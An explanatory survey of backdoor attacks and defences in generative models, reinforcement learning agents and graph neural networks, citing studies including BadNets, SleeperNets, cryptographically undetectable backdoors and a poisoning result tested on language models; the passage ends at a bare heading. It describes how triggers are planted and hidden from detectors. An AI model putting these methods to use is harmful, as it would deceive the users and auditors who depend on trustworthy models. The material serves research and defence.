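# Backdoors in deep generative models, reinforcement learning agents and graph neural networks

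## What a backdoor is, and how it differs in generators, agents and graph models

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately put into a machine learning model. It appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger, which the attacker knows and the model's user does not. On other inputs the model behaves normally. Training a large model is expensive, so companies and researchers pay others to do it, download finished models from public repositories, or train on data gathered from the internet. An attacker can insert a backdoor through any of these routes. Research on backdoors began in 2017 with models that classify images, and has since spread to models that generate images and text, agents that learn by trial and error, and networks that read graphs, such as molecules or social networks.

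### The stop sign with a sticker

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). A customer sends a network design and training data to an outside trainer, who sends back the trained weights (the numbers that fix how the network responds). The customer tests the network on images kept back from the trainer and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. Because the customer chose the design, a malicious trainer cannot add a separate trigger detector and must make the ordinary weights detect the trigger as well.

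Gu and colleagues used a dataset of 8,612 pictures of US traffic signs, labelled as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. They copied some of the stop-sign pictures, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of each sign, changed the label to "speed limit", and trained a network on the originals and the altered copies. The network classified 89.3% of clean signs correctly, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered copies. It classified 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

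The yellow square is the trigger, and the speed-limit label is the target behaviour. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the target behaviour, is 90.3%. Clean performance, how well the model works without the trigger, is 89.3%. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker altered. In the same paper's experiments on handwritten digits, 10% was enough.

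Clean performance is usually measured as a single average, which can hide a drop in accuracy on some categories. In the yellow-square network, accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9% while accuracy on warning signs rose, so overall accuracy hardly changed. A customer who checked each category separately might have become suspicious.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Backdoors*, give the general definition. Let $F$ be the honest model, $G$ the backdoored one, $T$ the operation that adds the trigger and $R$ the result the attacker wants. Then $G(x) = F(x)$ for a clean input $x$, and $G(T(x)) = R$. For a sticker on an image,

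$$T(x) = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p$$

where $p$ is the sticker's pattern, $m$ is a mask with 1 where the sticker goes and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. All this presupposes an input with fixed positions, an output that is a single answer, and training examples with labels to change. Generators, agents and graph networks each break at least one of these assumptions.

### Generators

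A generator produces new data instead of classifying existing data. Many image generators start from a latent vector, a random list of numbers, which the network turns into a picture. Different vectors give different pictures. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a second network learns to distinguish generated pictures from real ones, and the generator learns to produce pictures that the second network misclassifies as real. An autoencoder learns to compress data into short vectors and rebuild it from them. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. A language model extends a written prompt one fragment of text at a time.

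A GAN trained on unlabelled photographs has no labels for an attacker to flip. In *The Devil is in the GAN*, Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021) instead change the training objective. The new objective rewards the generator for producing normal outputs from latent vectors drawn from the usual random distribution, and the attacker's target outputs from vectors drawn from a second distribution that the attacker chooses. The trigger is therefore a region of the latent space, possibly a single point.

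Rawat and colleagues show that if the target outputs never occur among normal ones, perfect stealth requires the trigger vectors to have probability zero under ordinary sampling. An example is a generator of dinosaur cartoons that can also produce an offensive image. Ordinary use would never set off such a backdoor, so the attacker has to control the input or know the random seed (the number that fixes which "random" vectors the computer will draw). The attacker could fix the seed by publishing example code that sets it. Rawat and colleagues add, plausibly, that the mere possibility of vile output could force a company to withdraw a model.

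A generator that takes prompts is closer to the stop sign example, since anyone can type a trigger phrase. The target can also be a kind of output rather than one fixed output. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that answered a question correctly and then, if the trigger phrase was present, added an advertisement for a fictional product. The model wrote new advertisements to suit the question, beyond those in its training data, so counting successful attacks requires judging what the text means. A generator's output also often goes on to other systems, and *BadGraph* (2025), which studies a model that produces graphs from text, gives this as the reason backdoors in generators are particularly severe.

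### Agents trained by reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning agent acts in an environment over many steps. At each step it observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r$, a number that measures how well things are going. The rule by which it chooses actions is its policy, $\pi$. Later rewards count for less, according to a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and the value of a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there:

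$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\,]$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. Training consists of letting the agent act, recording what happened, and adjusting the policy towards actions that led to more reward.

*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) defines a backdoor in a reinforcement learning agent by two goals of the attacker. The agent should take a target action with high probability in any state that carries the trigger, whatever the consequences. In states without the trigger, the agent's value should stay as close as possible to that of an agent trained without the attack. The attacker has no labels to alter, but can alter rewards. The obvious method, which several early attacks used, is to put the trigger into some of the agent's observations and give a fixed bonus for the target action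 there and a fixed penalty for any other.

But an agent's actions determine which states it visits next, and so what data it learns from. Rathbun and colleagues used two small artificial environments to prove that a fixed bonus can fail however large it is. In one, a fast route and a slow route lead to the same finish. The fast route is better, but triggered states now give extra reward, so the agent learns to take the slow one, and its poor performance reveals the attack. In the other, a different action leads to later rewards that outweigh the bonus once $\gamma$ exceeds 0.5, so the agent never learns the target action. A traffic-sign classifier doesn't have this problem, because its answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next.

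Because an agent acts over time, the attacker also has a wider choice of target. The target can be a single action or an entire policy that the agent follows once the trigger appears, even after the trigger is no longer in view.

### Graph neural networks

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between them: atoms and bonds, or accounts and friendships. A graph neural network gives each node a list of numbers that describes it, and repeatedly updates the list by combining it with those of the node's neighbours. This is message passing. Yang, Li and Li (2024), in *Graph Neural Backdoor*, write one round of it as

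$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\big(W^{(l)}\,\phi\big(h_v^{(l)}, \{h_u^{(l)} : u \in N(v)\}\big)\big)$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the description of node $v$ after $l$ rounds, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, $\phi$ combines the descriptions (for example, by averaging), $W^{(l)}$ holds the learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. After $K$ rounds, a node's description can reflect anything up to $K$ edges away. The network can then label single nodes, such as accounts that may be fake, or edges. It can also pool all the descriptions to label the whole graph, for example to predict whether a molecule is toxic.

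Training graphs do have labels, so label-flipping works as it did for the stop sign, but the sticker is harder to adapt. In *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out that graphs have no coordinate system and differ in size, so there is no fixed position, such as the bottom right-hand corner, for a patch. Their trigger is a small subgraph. To insert one with $t$ nodes, they pick $t$ nodes of the target graph at random and replace the connections among them with those of the trigger. They also generate the trigger's connections at random, because a defender could search for a conspicuous pattern, such as a cluster in which every node connects to every other.

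*Graph Backdoor* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2020) goes further by fitting a different subgraph to each input, so only the rule for making triggers stays constant. An edge is either present or absent, so graph triggers cannot be faint overlays like those used to hide triggers in photographs. Position does matter when the task is to label nodes, because a trigger can influence only nodes within $K$ edges of it. Unlike putting a sticker on a stop sign, changing a molecule's bonds to insert a trigger makes it a different molecule, so its correct label may change.

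| Model | Trigger | Target behaviour | Attack success | Clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | A latent vector, a noise pattern or a phrase in the prompt | A chosen output, or a chosen kind of output | Share of triggered outputs that match the target, or their distance from it | Quality and variety of ordinary outputs |
| Reinforcement learning agent | A pattern in what the agent observes, sometimes another agent's moves | A chosen action or a whole policy | Probability of the target action in triggered states, or the reward lost | Total reward without the trigger |
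| Graph neural network | A small subgraph, with or without special node features | A chosen label for a graph, node or edge | Share of triggered graphs, nodes or edges that get the target label | Accuracy on clean graphs |

### What the attacker can reach

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training data and test data, because an attacker has to plant the trigger and later present it. The attacker can plant the trigger at several points.

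The least demanding attacks need access only to some of the training data. Li and colleagues cite an attack on face recognition that needed five poisoned pictures in a training set of 600,000. Attackers must alter far more pictures if they cannot change the labels, for instance because the victim does the labelling. One early attack of that sort had to alter more than 30% of the pictures in the target category.

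For agents, the equivalent is access to observations and rewards. Rathbun and colleagues assume the attacker has broken into the computer that trains the agent, a much stronger assumption than being able to add files to a public dataset. This attacker can tamper at each step of an episode, or wait until it ends and alter the record. Waiting requires no extra access and lets the attacker see how the episode turned out before changing anything.

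An attacker can also plant a backdoor through the training code. Li and colleagues describe an attack that hides an extra term in a software library's loss calculation. A victim who trains with that library produces a backdoored model, even though the attacker never has access to the victim's data or machines.

Finally, the attacker may alter finished weights and pass the model on. This can take far fewer resources than training a model. StyleGAN, a generator of realistic faces, took up to 40 days of GPU time to train, and Rawat and colleagues note that corrupting an existing model may need no training data. Xi and colleagues tampered with ready-made graph networks without knowing what classifier the user would add. Some of the damage can survive further training. When Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for US traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs, the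 new network scored 74.9% on clean pictures and 61.6% on pictures with the trigger.

Researchers call attackers "white-box" or "black-box" depending on how much they know or control, but they use the terms inconsistently. Li and colleagues, for example, classify the attack on training code as black-box. The terms are simpler for defenders. With white-box access they can inspect the weights, and with black-box access they can only send inputs and look at the outputs.

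### Weaknesses that nobody planted

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that an honestly trained model gets it wrong. Gu and colleagues compare such inputs to bugs in a model that nobody has tampered with. The attacker must search for an alteration that works, and usually has to search again for each new input, whereas someone who plants a backdoor can choose any trigger and reuse it on many inputs.

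That contrast is not sharp, because normally trained models can have similar weaknesses. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found 315 fixed alterations that act as triggers in 56 ordinary image and text models from the internet. In one standard image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the model put 93.82% of 50,000 test images in the same wrong category. In a model that judges whether film reviews are favourable, inserting the word "tomatoes" flipped the result for 90% of the test samples. Tao and colleagues attribute such weaknesses mainly to the make-up of the training data. Under their definition, a model has a backdoor vulnerability, whatever the cause, if it is accurate on clean inputs but one transformation reliably makes it give the wrong answer without changing what a human would say.

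A planted backdoor differs from an unplanted weakness in how it got into the model, and testing the model's behaviour may not reveal which of the two it has. The distinction hardly matters to an attacker, but it matters a great deal in detection, because a working trigger found in a model nobody tampered with is a real flaw, and calling it a backdoor wrongly accuses the supplier. Reese and colleagues, reporting on TrojAI, a US government research programme on detection, prefer to call such cases "natural vulnerabilities" because "trojan" implies intent. Tao and colleagues searched mostly classifiers, but agents have such weaknesses too. The best-known cases are Go programs that lose to opponents trained to exploit them.

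### Kinds of evidence

Proofs apply most broadly, because a theorem covers every model and attacker that meets its assumptions, including attacks nobody has invented yet. But real systems may not meet those assumptions. NIST notes that widely used algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that some cryptography has, and that people mostly adopt defences because they appear to work.

In most of the literature, researchers plant the backdoor themselves, so they know the trigger and can measure success exactly. These experiments show that an attack is possible if the attacker has the assumed access, but not that anyone has used it outside research. A defence that stops the attacks in a test may still fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence.

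A search for unplanted weaknesses can prove that one exists, but a failed search may only mean that the method was poor. Blind contests, in which the organisers know which models have backdoors and the detectors' designers do not, give reliable error rates, including false alarms, for the kinds of backdoor the organisers thought to plant. Only observation of models and data in public use provides evidence of how common backdoors are. However, observers have no confirmed record of which models and data contain backdoors, and they are most likely to miss the well-hidden ones.

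## Theory: what can be proved about hiding, finding and removing backdoors

Attacks and detectors have mostly developed by trial and error, with one group publishing a detector and another publishing an attack that gets past it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues were the first to ask, in cryptographic terms, whether a backdoor could escape every detector. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly keeps the ability to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and sells this service to applicants. The bank can test the classifier on past applications, but these will almost never contain the right alteration.

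Their backdoor consists of two algorithms. The first trains the classifier and produces a secret key, and the second uses the key to change any input slightly so that it gets a different label. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

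### A backdoor that only a signature can open

The first construction uses digital signatures to defeat any tester who can only query the model. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot forge one for a new message.

The attacker treats each input as a message followed by a possible signature, which might occupy the least significant digits of several fields. The attacker then adds a small network that checks the signature and replaces the original classifier's answer with the attacker's chosen one only if the signature is valid. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker signs the message part of an input and writes the signature into the rest.

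Finding an input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ would require forging a signature. The proof therefore assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. The construction works for any classifier, and seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. But it doesn't hide the signature checker from someone who reads the weights, so that person could discover the backdoor, though they still couldn't trigger it.

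Further training may not remove it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but has a gradient of zero for every loss function. Gradient descent changes weights in proportion to the gradient, so it leaves such a network exactly as it was. (A customer who noticed that training had no effect at all would have good reason to be suspicious.)

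### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

The second construction withstands a detector with white-box access, even one who also sees the training data and the random numbers used in training. The proof covers a simple network with one hidden layer. The training algorithm draws the hidden weights $g_i$ from a normal distribution and never changes them. It learns only the output weights $w_i$, and the classifier's answer is the sign of

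$$\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)$$

where $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries and $b_i$ is a random shift.

The attacker runs this algorithm faithfully on the customer's data, but draws the $g_i$ from a doctored distribution. Each $g_i$ looks like an ordinary random vector, but they all line up with a secret key so that adding the key to an input shifts every angle by about half a turn. A half-turn shift negates a cosine, so every term changes sign. A score of 0.7 therefore becomes roughly −0.7, and a rejected applicant gets the loan.

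Distinguishing the doctored vectors from honest ones is the continuous learning with errors problem. An efficient solution would also solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that underpin much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues give a similar construction for networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In this construction, the doctored weights vary slightly more along one secret direction that involves only a few coordinates. Detecting such a direction is the sparse PCA problem, which researchers believe is hard because an efficient solution would also find a fully connected group of nodes hidden in a large random graph.

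A customer could check every step of the training and still receive a backdoored model, unless the customer also supplied or certified the random numbers. But anyone who sees an input before and after triggering can subtract one from the other to get the key, which works on all other inputs. The construction also assumes that the hidden layer keeps its initial weights, whereas practitioners usually train every layer. Whether this kind of backdoor can survive training of every layer was left open.

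### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer who cannot detect a backdoor can still try to make it harmless. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues propose that the customer "immunise" a classifier each time they use it. The customer makes several copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on them and averages the answers. Two nearby inputs have almost the same noisy copies, so a small change can no longer flip the result. This method, a form of randomised smoothing, stops triggers that move the input much less than the noise does, and it preserves accuracy if the true labels vary smoothly. But more noise reduces accuracy, and an attacker who knows the noise level can design a trigger that makes larger changes.

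*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes another gap. The attacker can corrupt the model's answers for all inputs close to a chosen one, such as one person's tax return. Averaging the answers over those inputs then also gives a wrong result, while the model's overall accuracy hardly changes.

They instead query the model at points distributed like ordinary inputs, where an accurate model is mostly right, and compute the answer they need from the results. The idea comes from 1980s research on self-correcting programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo $n$ but gets a random 15% of inputs wrong. To find $x+y$, we can choose a random number $u$, use the program to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then use it again to add the two results. All three steps are right with probability about $0.85^3$, or 61%. Repeating this with new values of $u$ and taking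 the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, without our having to know which inputs the program gets wrong.

For a model that predicts a roughly linear quantity, the equivalent is to pick two random points on a line through the customer's input, extrapolate from the model's predictions at those points to estimate the value at the input, and take the median estimate over many repetitions. The method needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't depend on the number of input features, but the error grows as features are added. With 100 features, the basic theorem guarantees corrected predictions accurate to within 1 only if the model's own predictions are accurate to within 0.0005 on most inputs, and the attacker can still shift the corrected prediction within that margin. A refined version, which assumes that the noise in the true labels is not malicious, makes the error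 grow more slowly and removes any systematic bias.

For some yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show how to rebuild the whole model. They use a known algorithm to extract the important patterns from the suspect model, then use fresh labelled data to set the patterns' weights. The rebuilt model leaves out anything else the attacker added.

These guarantees assume nothing about the attacker, and the customer can check the model's average accuracy with a modest random sample. However, they require the true labels to have a simple structure (close to linear or polynomial, or dominated by a few patterns), which is a strong assumption for data such as photographs or loan applications.

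### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender can also judge each input as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker picks an honest function $f$ from some class and a distribution of inputs. The trigger $x^*$ is then chosen at random. Next, the attacker picks a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class, which must differ from $f$ at $x^*$ but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with an ordinary input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must decide which. The trigger is random because an attacker who could choose it could easily insert an undetectable backdoor.

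If computing time is unlimited, the defender can win almost always if and only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination. To win, the defender draws many small samples labelled by the suspect function, learns a new function from each, and rejects the input in question if most of the new functions label it differently from the suspect function. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is one in a million. A sample of 200,000 inputs then has at most a 20% chance of containing an altered point, so most of the new functions are learned from entirely unaltered labels. Large neural networks have a huge VC dimension, so the guarantee covers only backdoors that alter a tiny share of inputs.

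When computing time is limited, it matters how hard the class is to learn. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn. They also prove that general Boolean circuits have no efficient defence if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that compute the same thing.

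Defence can also take much less computation than learning. In a decision tree of yes-or-no questions, a leaf 20 questions deep receives about one random input in a million. A backdoor that changes the output on few inputs must involve a deep leaf, so the defender can check how deep each input goes, which takes no longer than running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues leave open the case of shallow circuits, which lies between decision trees and circuits in general.

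### Attempts on modern networks

The white-box proof for random features works because everyone knows what honest hidden weights look like: they follow a normal distribution. Nobody has such a description for the weights of a trained network. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, get round this by adding noise. They take a trained image classifier and alter only its final, fully connected layers. If $w$ is the list of weights feeding one of the chosen neurons, they compare

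$$w' = w + \eta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tilde w = w + \eta + \xi s$$

where $\eta$ is random noise, $s$ is a secret direction with few non-zero entries and $\xi$ is a random strength. The $w'$ belong to a harmless reference model and the $\tilde w$ to the backdoored one. A faint pattern added to the image produces a signal along the secret direction, and each altered layer passes it on to the next until it reaches the target class.

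Choudhary and colleagues prove that distinguishing the two models is at least as hard as sparse PCA. They also prove that the noise alone changes none of the original classifier's decisions if the classifier makes them by a sufficient margin. An efficient detector must therefore either miss backdoored models or flag harmless ones. In tests on CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, the attack succeeded on 93.5% to 99.6% of triggered images across three architectures. Accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a customer with a comparable clean model could notice the largest drop. Across all the datasets in the study, three existing detectors did little better than guessing, averaging the equivalent of 56% accuracy.

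Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that ordinary training would not produce the reference model. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, since a sound detector has to accept any model that behaves harmlessly. That is correct, but the theorem doesn't rule out a cruder rule, under which a model repository would reject every model that seems to have noise added to its last layers, harmless or not. The theorem also describes what happens as layers grow ever wider, and gives no figure for a network of a particular size.

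Eggen and colleagues avoid the artificial noise by amplifying a direction that a trained network already uses to separate two classes. They conjecture but don't prove that detection is intractable in practice. They concede that the original proof doesn't carry over, partly because their secret direction is not random and a defender could estimate it. In 16 tests on two architectures, the backdoor moved between 85% and 100% of triggered images to the target class, and Neural Cleanse, a widely used trigger inversion method, missed it every time. But the same triggers often worked on the clean network too. In one test, the clean network classified 91% of triggered cars as trucks, compared with 95% for the backdoored network. In another, the trigger's success rate rose from 0% to 89% after the backdoor was planted. So the planted change sometimes causes nearly all of the effect and sometimes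 adds little to an existing weakness.

Two other constructions apply beyond image classifiers. Kalavasis and colleagues turn a network into a Boolean circuit, hide a backdoor in it with indistinguishability obfuscation and turn it back into a network. According to Choudhary and colleagues, this works for arbitrary networks and language models, but the obfuscation remains impractical. Draguns and colleagues (2024), in *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, build cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. According to Eggen and colleagues, no efficient search can find an input that sets off the backdoor, even with full access to the weights, although the construction is not fully undetectable. Even the best-designed trigger inversion would therefore fail against such a model.

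### What poisoned labels cannot hide

All these constructions require control over the weights or the random numbers, but many attackers can only poison training data. For that case, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved a result that favours the defender. Let $V$ be the trigger rule, with $V(x)=1$ if input $x$ should set off the backdoor and 0 if not. The rule may be as simple as the presence of one word, or as broad as a writing style that allows endless different triggers. Blocking triggers one at a time is useless against a broad rule, so the defender needs to recover the rule itself. The question is whether an attacker could install a rule that nobody else can work out.

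Kaneko's answer is no, provided that the rule enters training only through the labels of the examples. Suppose that the attacker trains on $m$ examples labelled by $V$, and that the resulting model fails to respond to a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggered inputs and responds wrongly to a share $\varepsilon_0$ of the others. Let $h(x)=1$ if the trained model shows the target behaviour on $x$. Lemma 1 is that the training procedure is an efficient learner for $V$, with error

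$$\Pr[h(x)\neq V(x)] \le \varepsilon_1 \Pr[V(x)=1] + \varepsilon_0 \Pr[V(x)=0]$$

The proof is short. The training procedure gets information about the rule only from the labels, so anyone with an equally large labelled sample from the same source can run it too. The resulting model responds to nearly the same inputs, so one can compute $V$ by observing when it responds.

For example, suppose an attacker uses 10,000 examples, a tenth of all inputs contain a trigger, and the backdoor misses 5% of triggered inputs and wrongly responds to 2% of the rest. Its error rate is $0.05\times 0.1 + 0.02\times 0.9 = 0.023$. A defender with 10,000 labelled examples can rerun the training and expect a rule that is wrong on about 2.3% of inputs.

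Poisoning therefore cannot install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn. The defender can reconstruct any rule that poisoning can install, using no more examples than the attacker used. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the defender can read the key if it is in the prompt, and the lemma applies if the key affects the weights only through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, the trigger was a value of at least 512 in one secret position. Under a hard rule, the model had to multiply each number by its own secret weight, add the products, and check whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. The defender trained the same base model on the same number of labelled examples, but to answer yes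 or no rather than produce the target output.

| Trigger rule, with 10,000 poisoned triggers | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. With the hard rule, the attacker's models still got 82% to 87% of their training examples right, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. With only 16 numbers, the hard rule is not cryptographically secure. The experiment shows that ordinary training fails to learn it, but does not test whether a specialised algorithm could.

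In another experiment, the trigger was a set of one to ten phrases that all had to appear together. The defender needed about as many examples as the attacker, regardless of the number of phrases. Kaneko then withheld the correct labels, so the defender had to find likely triggers by trigger inversion and label them by observing the backdoored model. This worked as well as having correct labels for one or two phrases, took roughly three times as many examples for three to eight, and mostly failed for ten. The attacker and defender also reached nearly equal accuracy on three published attacks, based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics.

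The theorem's main limit is that the defender must already have representative, correctly labelled examples of triggered inputs. Someone inspecting a downloaded model usually has none, and an attacker can make triggers rare. The theorem also concerns reconstructing the rule, and gives no method for detecting that a model has a backdoor. It doesn't cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised against a secret key. It is compatible with the cryptographic constructions above because those insert the backdoor in other ways.

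### Projecting the trigger away from an agent

*Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a defence for reinforcement learning agents that needs no retraining. The user first runs the agent in an environment known to be free of triggers and records the states it observes, each a list of $D$ numbers. The user then finds the $d$ directions in which these states vary appreciably, which span the safe subspace $E$. From then on, the user projects each observation onto $E$, which removes everything outside it, before passing it to the agent.

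Suppose that the third number in a state is always 0 in clean play, and that the trigger sets it to 255. Projection turns (12, 40, 255) back into (12, 40, 0). In general, if the true state is $s$ and the trigger adds a vector $f$ at right angles to $E$, then

$$P_E(s+f) = P_E s + P_E f = P_E s$$

and the agent acts as if the trigger were absent. The theorem bounds how much value the agent can still lose compared with the best policy:

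$$V^* - V \le \frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i>d}\lambda_i} + \epsilon$$

Here $L$ limits how sharply the policy can change between similar states, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and the $\lambda_i$ measure how much clean states vary in the directions that projection removes. The last term, $\epsilon$, is the error from estimating $E$ with a limited number of clean states, and it shrinks as that number grows.

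The bound is loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can be worth more than 100, but the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 10,000. The guarantee is therefore useful only if clean states hardly vary outside the safe subspace. The method did better than the bound suggests when Bharti and colleagues tested it on two Atari games. In Boxing, the trigger was a change to an unused byte of memory, and in Breakout, where the player clears a wall of tiles with a ball, it was a small square in a corner of the screen. Given enough clean states, the agents played as well with the trigger as without it. This took at most 24 clean states in Boxing and thousands in Breakout.

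The defence depends on the assumption that the trigger lies outside the safe subspace, but an attacker need not choose such a trigger. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, used a missing tile in Breakout as the trigger. The rules of the game make this gap practically impossible, but it looks like many ordinary gaps, so projection did not remove it and the agent kept failing. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also reports a trigger that breaks the defence in Q\*bert, another Atari game. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies the projection to agents that manage mobile phone networks and reports full recovery with as few as eight clean states, but it makes the same assumption about the trigger.

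### Which models the theorems cover

Most of these theorems are about classifiers, though those on removal without detection also cover models that predict a number. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues' signature construction works for any classifier, in principle including one that takes graphs as input. But the attacker has to hide a signature in the input, and a molecule has few bonds that can be changed unnoticed. The proof by Choudhary and colleagues covers image classifiers that end in fully connected layers of ReLU units.

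Among generative models, the constructions of Kalavasis and Draguns apply to language models. Kaneko's lemma also applies to them, because it requires only a way to check whether the output shows the target behaviour. The lemma does not depend on architecture, so it also applies to graph classifiers poisoned through their labels, although Kaneko tested only language models. It does not apply to the GAN attack described earlier, which uses no labels.

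The lemma doesn't carry over directly to agents, because it assumes that training inputs come from a fixed distribution, and an agent's actions shape its training data. The projection theorem was proved for agents. The guarantees behind the SleeperNets and inception attacks also concern agents, but they cover whether an attack achieves its goals, not whether a defender could detect it. For graph classifiers, randomised smoothing offers a guarantee against triggers that change only a small part of the graph.

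## Experiments on GANs and autoencoders

Research on backdoors in generators began with GANs and variational autoencoders, the most popular deep generative models at the time. A GAN trains its generator alongside a discriminator, a second network that learns to recognise generated pictures. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is an autoencoder whose training also pushes the latent vectors towards a standard normal distribution, so that the decoder, the half that rebuilds pictures, can later turn random vectors into new pictures. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2021) surveyed attacks on both kinds of model in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data* and found only two papers on poisoning, compared with seven on misleading a trained model with altered inputs.

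### Turning a red light green

Generators that take a picture as input and return an altered version are easy to attack with familiar methods. Ding, Tian and colleagues, in *Poisoning Attack on Deep Generative Models in Autonomous Driving*, attacked a GAN that removes raindrops from a self-driving car's camera images. The GAN learns from pairs of pictures that show the same view with and without raindrops. The researchers altered 6.25% of the pairs. In half of these, they pasted a red traffic light and a cartoon pattern into the rainy picture, and a green light and the same pattern into the clear one. In the other half, they pasted a red light into both pictures, without the pattern.

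The trained network removed raindrops almost as well as before (two standard measures of image quality fell by 0.35% and 1.56%), but it also turned red lights green when the pattern was present. Ding and colleagues used the same approach on a translation model, which learned to translate "trillion" into German as "Millionen" when the number before it was 2.

They then tried two defences designed for classifiers. Fine-pruning removes neurons that are rarely active on clean data and retrains the rest. It made the network worse at removing raindrops and did not fully remove the backdoor. After fine-pruning, a poisoned network turned red lights black, which is also dangerous. The other defence sorts the training examples into two clusters by the network's internal activity. One cluster is supposed to contain the poisoned examples, but each got about half of them.

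In this attack, the clear picture has the same role as the label in the stop sign example. *I2I Backdoor (2024)* also studies networks that alter pictures, including ones that remove noise before the picture goes to a separate classifier. In that case, the attacker wants the classifier to misclassify the cleaned-up picture. A GAN that starts from random numbers takes no input picture, so the trigger can't be a sticker on one.

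### A trigger among the random numbers

In *BAAAN*, Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020) put the trigger in the latent vector by setting its last number to −100. The vector's numbers normally come from a standard normal distribution and almost always lie between −4 and 4, so ordinary use would never set off the backdoor.

The generator trains against two discriminators. One compares its outputs from clean vectors with ordinary pictures, and the other its outputs from triggered vectors with the attacker's target pictures. The generator's loss gives equal weight to both. In one experiment, a generator of small colour photographs produced handwritten digits when triggered. Salem and colleagues measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is lower for better generators. Compared with a clean GAN, the FID was only 1.6%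 worse for the photographs and about 3.4% worse for the digits.

Salem and colleagues also attacked autoencoders, using a coloured square in the corner of the input as the trigger. On photographs of celebrities, the backdoored autoencoder rebuilt clean pictures with a mean squared error of 0.0031, about 0.0004 more than an autoencoder without a backdoor. When the square was present, it returned the negative of the picture with an error of 0.0036. Businesses use autoencoders to detect fraud, because an autoencoder trained on normal records rebuilds unusual ones badly. The researchers suggest that a backdoor could defeat this check, but they tested only pictures.

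### A loss with two terms

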